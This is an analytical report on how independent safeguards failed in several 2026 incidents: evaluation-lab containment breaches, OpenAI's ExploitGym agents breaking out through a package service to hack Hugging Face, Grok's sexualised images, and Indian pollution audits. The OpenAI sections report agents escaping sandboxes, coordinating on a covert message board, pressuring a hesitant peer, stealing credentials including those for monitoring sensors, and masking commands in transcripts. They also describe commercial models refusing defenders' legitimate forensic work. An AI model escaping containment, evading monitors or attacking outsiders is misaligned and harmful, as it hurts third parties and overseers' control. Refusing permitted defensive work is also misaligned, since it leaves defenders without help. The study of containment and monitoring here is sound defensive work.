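Irregular's incidents do not show that developers would be safer testing alone. AISI built its own environment and still had an incident. Anthropic reviewed its internal tests and found several configuration errors that its models had used, although none led to a breach outside. If the four developers each built their own environment, each would need people who can build realistic company networks and seal them properly, and each could make a different mistake.

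A shared contractor can also pass warnings between its customers. OpenAI learned of its own incident eight days after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, because Anthropic had searched its records and told Irregular. Without a shared contractor, a similar error at OpenAI might have stayed hidden until OpenAI looked for it. But one fault also reaches every customer, and some faults are much harder to notice than a break-in. If a contractor's scenarios were too easy or too hard, several developers could misjudge their models in the same direction and choose the wrong safeguards for release. Using different contractors for some of the tests would help expose such an error.

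### What changed afterwards

Irregular disabled the affected scenario and expanded its manual review of runs. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular also cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. That removes the immediate danger but makes the tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A model that looks harmless in a test without internet access could be more dangerous after release.

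By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed outside testing under new rules. Testers should seal the environment by default and confirm the seal before each evaluation. They should also let the model try to break out under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved. Prompts should forbid internet access rather than say there is none, so that the instruction still holds if the model turns out to have access. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model leaves the permitted area. These rules restore several layers of protection, but they depend on testers following them, just as the old arrangement depended on Irregular's configuration.

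AISI is adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring, and OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers. Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing but gave no publication date. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. AISI also planned a METR review. A single reviewer can compare the two cases closely, but METR may overlook the same things in both.

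## OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026: a breach caught by another organisation

The breach of Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to look for the Irregular incidents, began in a hacking test that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets for download, had no part in the test. It detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the breach before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

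The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may be impossible. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet. They could still install software through Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted package service that could download from the internet.

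Agents that were stuck on a task learned to use Artifactory to get online and to leave each other messages, creating what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls an unintended message board. The agents expected Hugging Face to hold material about the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its internal systems. They gained administrator-level access to some of its server clusters and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym and a related test.

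### The same weeks at the two companies

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices an agent using the message board and agents getting online | |
| 27 June | Alert; staff let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Alert; staff take Artifactory offline and rebuild it | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents get online again | |
| 11 July | Tests continue | Agents obtain credentials, then run commands on its servers |
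| 13 July | Tests continue | Staff cut off the intruders |
| 16 July | | Announces the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | Alert; staff begin stopping ExploitGym | |
| 20 July | Finds stolen Hugging Face credentials and reports them | Has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

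The alert on 27 June came from a security tool that had detected scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. By 5 July, the agents had overloaded Artifactory, and staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI then revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and reported it to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were online again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

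Hugging Face first lost credentials at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the last action it recorded came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July. By then its security team had cut the intruders' network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the full report by the technology company noze. OpenAI took 22 days from the June alert to begin shutting ExploitGym down. The comparison somewhat favours Hugging Face, because an intruder on live servers is more obviously an emergency than odd traffic on a research network.

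### What a second organisation added

OpenAI's staff had an innocent explanation for what they saw, because the ExploitGym test requires models to hack. Hugging Face had no such explanation for an intruder on its servers, so the intrusion alone was reason enough to act. Its staff were still puzzled. OODA Loop's *How the Futuristic Hack by Rogue OpenAI Models Unfolded* quotes the co-founder Thomas Wolf, who couldn't understand why the attacker looked only at cybersecurity datasets, which human attackers don't usually want.

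Hugging Face also had its own tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts its security alerts, and that several alerts taken together revealed the breach. None of this depended on OpenAI's monitoring or its staff's judgement. Hugging Face also lost nothing by removing the intruders, whereas OpenAI had to interrupt its own research to stop them.

But Hugging Face did not prevent the break-in. The agents used flaws in its software, and a configuration error meant that one stolen credential gave access to several clusters. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody rated the alerts serious enough or connected them in time. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

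Hugging Face was also the victim most likely to notice, because the agents did the most there. During the attack, the agents used exposed login details to enter four accounts at four online services, and OpenAI (2026) said it would notify the services' owners. Logging in to one customer account with a valid password leaves far less to detect than taking over internal servers.

Shutting the agents out protected only Hugging Face. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Hugging Face did not know about the test or whose model was attacking it, so it could neither stop the test nor warn OpenAI. In its announcement on 16 July, it considered that the agents might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight (downloadable) model, when in fact a developer had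 switched off the safeguards for a test.

### One package service and one shared credential

OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox, blocked the internet with a network filter, and used security tools to watch for suspicious activity. Artifactory provided a way past most of these barriers. Every sandbox needed to reach it, so it connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. It also needed internet access, so it offered a route around the filter. On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to get online directly, and the filter stopped it. It then got online through Artifactory.

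Many of the sandboxes also used the same Artifactory credential. In May, the agents created the first message board without exploiting a security flaw, because the shared credential already let them write files where others could read them. In June, they used it as the starting point for obtaining an administrator's credential. After the July outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work but kept the shared service, which every sandbox could reach and which therefore remained a common cause of failure. Within days, the agents had found a way to write messages without any credential, by putting the text in folder names.

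The message board also made the agents' own judgement less useful as a safeguard. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way onto the internet. On average 1.2 of them get out, and there is a 70% chance that at least one does. If the agents share a message board, one success is enough to let out all 1,200. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

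OpenAI's earlier containment failures may have made the model less safe. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and OpenAI had trained it while agents could already use the message board and get online through Artifactory. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system became more common, and OpenAI found cases where the model had been rewarded for such probing. If so, this was a cascade, in which training in an environment with security gaps taught the model to look for gaps in the next one. OpenAI says only that the training may have contributed, and nobody has trained the same model in a sealed environment to compare.

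Because OpenAI decided to test the models at full strength, the agents ran without several more safeguards: the classifiers, the instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial coding agents to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its commercial setup cut the models' tendency to compromise other systems to less than 1% of the previous level. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These safeguards did not fail in July, because OpenAI had not turned them on. OpenAI had to switch off the classifiers to measure hacking ability, but a monitor able to stop an agent from leaving the test might not have spoiled the result.

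The security tools worked more than once, but people mishandled the alerts. In late May, a team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access, and the June responders had also found the board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the outage as a security flaw to repair and did not foresee that the agents would look for another. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the technical report for omitting the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell why the on-call staff made the most important decision, which was to let the test run on 27 June.

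### OpenAI's case for independent controls

OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent breaches, detect them and limit the damage. It reasons that groups of agents can search for gaps quickly and thoroughly, so companies should expect them to get past any single control.

In response, OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents ran. It is placing high-risk tests behind two separate barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so breaking out of the sandbox alone no longer gives a path to the internet. It also forbids indirect internet access for such tests, which would have ruled out using Artifactory as a relay.

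OpenAI is also changing how it detects problems. It had used another model to read the written reasoning of some of its agents, mainly those that wrote code for its staff, and is extending this to training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and they should pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop ExploitGym. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. An attacker could have used those credentials to try to stop the tool from detecting activity, so keeping them in a separate store would be a simple way to make the monitoring more independent.

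OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, and it had already had two weeks' warning from the June alert. A faster alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, so the rule about pausing within 30 minutes may matter more than the monitor.

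OpenAI still runs all these controls, so its staff could dismiss the alarms from every layer if they again assume that hacking during a hacking test is harmless. OpenAI also plans to use its own models to search the new defences for weaknesses, and those models may overlook the same weaknesses as its engineers and monitors.

### METR and Redwood Research's investigation

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published their own account the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board in the week of the attack and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Once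 it was under way, over 90% of the agents then active on the board took part, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigation also corrected Hugging Face's account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had inferred from thousands of records in its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI held, and found that many of them already had a way to produce the right answers within hours. These agents believed that a grader would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. OpenAI's own grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

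The two reports seem to disagree about whether the agents falsified records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These were small trials. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs. The question is important because a grader, a monitor and a human reviewer can all depend on the same transcript, and if an agent can alter it, all three could miss the same action.

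OpenAI limited the investigation. It chose the dates, supplied the data and could remove confidential information, though the investigators report that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI and received no payment except free use of its models. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it responded, so nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of the June and July alerts.

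The investigators had to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that they can't rule out that it lied. A model from another developer would not have been judging copies of itself, although models from different developers also share many errors.

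### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's defenders, while OpenAI's agents worked without safeguards. The defenders wanted an AI model to sort through more than 17,000 records of the attack, which meant submitting the attacker's actual commands and malicious code. They first tried commercial models, which blocked these requests because, as Hugging Face put it, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

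Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company. The work was urgent because the agents had disguised what they took, and Hugging Face couldn't cancel credentials it didn't know were stolen. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

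Hugging Face's first announcement mentioned "providers" without naming any. Its 27 July report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes the report's statement that they "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic is thus the only provider known to have blocked Hugging Face. The attack came about two weeks after Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a stricter classifier for hacking requests. The classifier may have made refusals more frequent, but it would not by itself explain Opus's refusals.

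Another case does involve two providers. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team that asked both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for help with legitimate security work, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker. Both models refused requests from the team. The likely common cause is that both companies' safeguards judge a request by its text, and a defender's text can look the same as an attacker's.

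Overlapping errors reduce false alarms when a request must pass every filter, but they hurt a defender who needs only one of several providers to accept a request. Suppose three providers each refuse half of all forensic requests. All three refuse the same request 12.5% of the time if their refusals are independent, and 50% of the time if they always refuse the same ones. But more variety between providers also helps attackers. If each provider independently stops 90% of attacks, an attacker who can try all three gets past at least one 27% of the time.

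Before anyone knew who the attacker was, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models would do (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A day later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was an American developer's models running with reduced safeguards. The incident therefore supports both sides of the argument, because safeguards delayed the defenders but reduced safeguards had also helped cause the attack.

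Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that defenders need open models because nobody can refuse them permission to use one during an attack. His company's business depends on open models, but his point holds for any firm with the computers to run one. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model in advance, and says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. However, an attacker can use the same open model, and a small firm may not have the hardware or staff to run it.

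Providers can also check who is asking. OpenAI has accepted Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved defenders broader access to its models for security work. Because the text of a request cannot establish who sent it, this check could reduce false alarms without weakening the safeguards for everyone else. It only helps firms that are approved before they need it, and attackers would have a reason to steal approved accounts.

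### How the companies matched their evidence

After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI did not immediately connect the breach to its own models. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. It had not yet found any sign that its tests were involved, so the two companies had nothing to compare.

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff searched files that the agents had stored in someone else's account at an outside service. They found credentials for Hugging Face and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI understood what had happened. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. All of these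 details were unlikely to match by coincidence, even if the credentials alone could have.

If Hugging Face had the server's name by 17 July and had passed it on, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before the agents took control of its research cluster. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found the name. Publishing such details can show an attacker how much the victim knows, but the victim could still send them privately to companies whose systems appear in its logs.

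After the match, each company filled gaps in the other's account. Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' records from the outside computer that the agents had used as a base. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report and named Artifactory as the service its agents had exploited, which Hugging Face had left out. JFrog repaired the flaws, so other companies that use Artifactory could protect themselves.

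Such openness exposes the company at fault to the risk of prosecution. Schneier asks why the US government is not prosecuting OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control across the early internet. Prosecution would give developers a stronger reason to contain their tests, but it would also give a developer that finds a stranger's credentials in its own files a reason not to call the owner. Such a call is how both companies learned who had attacked Hugging Face.

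## Grok's sexualised images in January 2026: developer, platform, app stores and regulators

Around New Year 2026, the chatbot Grok published millions of sexualised images on the social network X, which was not separate from Grok's developer. The Record's *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X* notes that X and Grok were both units of Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI has since become part of SpaceX. Hugging Face, by contrast, could shut out OpenAI's agents without asking OpenAI because it was a separate company. Apple and Google, which distribute both the X and Grok apps, were independent of xAI, and so were the regulators.

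### What Grok allowed and how many images it made

A user could reply to someone's photo on X with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered photo publicly. Journalists reported cases in May 2025. The practice spread in late December. According to The Independent, X offered a feature for altering real photos on 29 December. People used it to undress women and, in some cases, children.

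The most widely quoted estimate, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. With AI assistance, it classed 12,995 of these (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that CCDH counted images showing sexual positions, bodily fluids or revealing clothing, including swimwear, so the total does not show how many images were illegal.

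CCDH also estimated that more than 23,000 of the images showed children. That is 0.5% of the total, based on about 100 images in the sample. Because of sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could widen that range.

The New York Times separately estimated 1.8 million sexualised images, a figure that heise online's *Analyses* describes as conservative and limited to images of women. The newspaper's estimate covers nine days and the other covers 11, so their daily averages, about 200,000 and 270,000, are closer than their totals.

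CCDH's period ended the day before X first restricted the feature. By then no app store or government had publicly limited Grok either.

| Party | Step taken | Days after 29 December |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK regulator | Asked X for an explanation, 5 January | 7 |
| X and xAI | Limited Grok's public image replies to paying users, 9 January | 11 |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok, 10 January | 12 |
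| Malaysia | Blocked Grok, 11 January | 13 |
| California | Announced an investigation, 14 January | 16 |
| European Commission | Opened a formal investigation, 26 January | 28 |
| Apple | Rejected updates and threatened removal, by 30 January | At most 32 |
| Google | None made public | |

### One owner for the developer and the platform

xAI says it strictly prohibits users from making explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images) of people without their consent, or using its tools to undress real people. It seems to have had few staff to enforce this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

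X had its own safeguards, which included removing illegal posts and suspending accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires it to assess the risks of its service every year, and again before adding a feature that could critically affect those risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or a related system.

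In early January, an X spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. But Grok's own account was publishing the images, and X let it continue. X could have suspended the account until xAI fixed the problem, as a platform with no stake in Grok could have, but that would have meant one part of Musk's company overruling another.

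On 9 January, X limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers. Everyone else could still use the "Edit image" button on X and Grok's separate app and website. According to DW, xAI wanted to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool. Paying users are easier to identify. US Senator Ron Wyden replied that X was merely making some users "pay for the privilege of producing horrific images".

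X's safety team announced broader restrictions on 14 January. It said it had blocked Grok's account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop people on X from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where this was illegal. TechSpot noted reports that users could easily get round the editing block. On 26 January, CBS News reported that both X and the separate Grok app still let users digitally undress other people.

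The second restriction made X's technical safeguard depend on each country's law. In countries that had not banned such images, neither the law nor the filter would protect people.

Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. His statement is consistent with CCDH's estimate, which includes children in swimwear, but harder to reconcile with findings from AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit. It examined 800 items made with Grok's separate app and website, and almost a tenth showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual situations.

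xAI restricted image generation in the separate app and website to subscribers in March. Three months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform.

### Reports from users

Users could report an image to X, and victims could go to the police, but only after Grok had made the image. At the rate CCDH measured, Grok was making about 190 sexualised images a minute.

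CCDH found that 29% of the images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, a week after the sampling period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X or the original posters had therefore removed most of the rest, though anyone with a direct link could still open images from deleted posts. The figures do not show how many removals followed a user's report.

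Irish police also received reports about Grok's images and by March had 244 investigations under way, about half involving suspected child sexual abuse material.

### Apple and Google

Both app stores had rules against such content. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* quotes Apple's ban on "overly sexual or pornographic material", and CyberScoop quotes Google's requirement that apps prohibit users from creating content that facilitates exploitation or abuse.

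On 9 January, Senator Ron Wyden and two other Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The press release, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden), contrasts the companies' inaction with how quickly they removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. Campaigners made a similar demand of Google in a letter dated 14 January (UltraViolet, *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations*, 2026).

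X and Grok stayed in the stores, and Apple appeared to be doing nothing. In fact, it was negotiating privately, as it told the senators in a letter of 30 January that NBC News obtained in April. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* sets out the sequence:

1. Apple found both apps in violation of its rules and demanded a plan for better content moderation.
2. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the changes "didn't go far enough".
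3. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had substantially resolved its violations but Grok had not.
4. Apple rejected the Grok version and warned that it could remove the app.
5. xAI made further changes, and Apple approved a later version.

Apple could reject a fix that xAI considered good enough, and no team inside xAI had comparable power to do so. Apple also reviewed the X and Grok apps separately, so it noticed that Grok had made less progress than X in fixing the problem.

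Apple's method had weaknesses, though. Rejecting an update normally leaves the previous version in the store, so people could keep using Grok during the negotiations. Even removing the app would not have affected Grok's website. Apple also kept its findings private, so users could not know that it had judged the app in violation.

The approved version reduced the problem but did not end it. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* cites an April NBC investigation that found far fewer sexualised images than in January but still documented dozens in a month. Some users got round the restrictions by asking for towels, sports bras or skintight costumes instead of bikinis.

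Google has not published a reply to the senators or said whether it made similar demands. It may have acted privately, as Apple did.

### Countries that blocked Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, without waiting for an investigation elsewhere or a fix from xAI. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January.

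A national block works without the developer's cooperation and immediately keeps many people from seeing or making the images, although it also cuts off legitimate uses. It doesn't stop someone abroad from altering a photo of an Indonesian woman.

The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia restored access after 12 days because X had added safety measures. Three days later, CBS reported that the tools still worked. Indonesia restored access after 22 days. By lifting the blocks, regulators who had acted independently of xAI went back to relying on its safeguards.

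The threat of a block probably gave these countries bargaining power. Japan's government asked X's local subsidiary for improvements on 9 January and had received no answer a week later. Japan's AI law has no penalties for ignoring such a request.

X announced its broader restrictions four days after Indonesia's block. By then Ofcom had opened its investigation, the senators had written to the app stores, and Apple may already have rejected the first update. The effect of the blocks on X's decision therefore cannot be separated from the effects of these other actions.

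### Investigations in Britain, the EU and California

The UK regulator was quicker than most to contact X. Ofcom (2026) wrote to the company on 5 January, set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It called X's restrictions of 14 January a welcome development but continued the investigation to find out what had gone wrong.

UK law covered only part of the problem. The Online Safety Act applies to images that users share with each other, including posts on X. The same duties do not apply to images made in a private exchange with a chatbot that does not search the internet. Ofcom (2026) therefore announced on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, only whether that service kept children away from pornography. Apple had no such limit, and it had pressed xAI hardest on that service's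 app.

Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X* reported in January that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had urged Ofcom to finish quickly. The latest update in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), from 14 October, contains no provisional decision. Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content so that it could move faster. During the investigation, it also found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, a flaw unrelated to the Grok images, which X corrected. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

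The EU took longer to open a case. The Commission ordered X to preserve data (Creatives Unite, *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*). It took note of the restrictions announced in mid-January but still opened a formal investigation on 26 January. The case concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

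The EU's €120 million fine against X in late 2025 was for breaches unrelated to Grok, including the design of X's blue checkmarks, though it sometimes appears in accounts of the Grok case. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the investigation behind the fine took two years and that the US government is now supporting X's court challenge. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

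California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January, the same day as X's broader restrictions and probably too late to have prompted them. Nine days later, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop allowing sexual deepfakes. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued the company in California in March over images that a Grok user had made from their photos, and the city of Baltimore sued under consumer protection law.

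Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Privacy regulators in Britain and Ireland opened their own investigations in February.

Governments have also changed the law. Since 6 February, the UK has banned creating an intimate image of someone without their consent, or asking for one. Previously, the offence was sharing such an image. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of these images. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if the Commission does not enforce existing ones.

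### Why the safeguards acted late

Common ownership is a plausible explanation for X's delay, because X had no separate management to object to Grok. The public record shows who owned the companies, that X left Grok out of its reports, and that X let Grok's account continue. It includes no internal discussion in which anyone at X proposed switching the feature off. Common ownership cannot explain the app stores' conduct, because Musk does not own them.

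Critics also blame the profit motive. Image generation became part of a paid subscription, and Wyden accused Musk of profiting from the abuse of children. Vergnolle points to French prosecutors' suspicion that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. These are accusations about motive, and xAI gave an innocent explanation for the restriction to subscribers. Apple was still prepared to remove Grok, although app stores usually earn a commission on subscriptions.

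The stores were lax with other developers too. In January, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photos. In the group's later investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven after outsiders pointed them out. The stores' slowness can therefore be explained without assuming that they feared Musk or his political allies.

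In Britain, legal uncertainty kept Ofcom from investigating the separate Grok service. That uncertainty is a weak excuse for X, because sharing intimate images without consent was already illegal in the UK, as was possessing sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. Apple and Google could enforce their own rules without any new law.

Apple and the regulators relied on the same source of warning, public reports, though no party has said that it was waiting for another to act. Apple contacted the developers after complaints and news coverage, and Ofcom acted on widespread reports. Google told the Tech Transparency Project that it investigates violations "when [they] are reported to us". Coverage in May 2025 had not prompted a comparable response, so the later safeguards all stayed inactive until the images became a major news story.

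A regulator can also look for problems itself. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices it controls. X, Apple or Google could have found the problem with a similar test when the editing feature appeared on 29 December, using a single photo and a one-line request.

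## Auditors and regulators: who pays them and what they are shown

Ofcom and the European Commission opened their investigations of Grok after its images had spread. Audits should find such faults earlier, because an outsider checks a company's safeguards at regular intervals. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market that worked differently. They changed the rules for audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to find out how this arrangement affects the results.

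### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. For the plants in the study, a private audit firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports.

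Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for reformed audits in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old rules.

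| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it negotiated | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In 2010, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

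The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. They never audited these plants, so they had no clients there to please. Near the end of the second year, they also took surprise measurements at plants with ordinary audits, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust in chimney gases, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured, 59% were over the limit. Reporting a figure just under the limit was probably safest for everyone, since it counted as a pass and cost less than measuring properly.

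Across all pollutants, ordinary audits reported 84.5% of readings as within the limits, compared with 55.7% in the colleges' measurements. The colleges found violations in the other 44.3% of readings, and the auditors hid about two thirds of these (28.8 of the 44.3 percentage points). Under the reformed rules, false passes fell by about 80%, and by the same calculation auditors hid about 14% of violations.

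Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at those with reformed audits. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends on a few very dirty plants, since capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the effect.

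The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most reason to cut, since the regulator responded most harshly to very high readings. Over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit were a warning of closure or an order to cut off utilities, the harshest it gave, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on the results.

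### Why separate auditors made the same error

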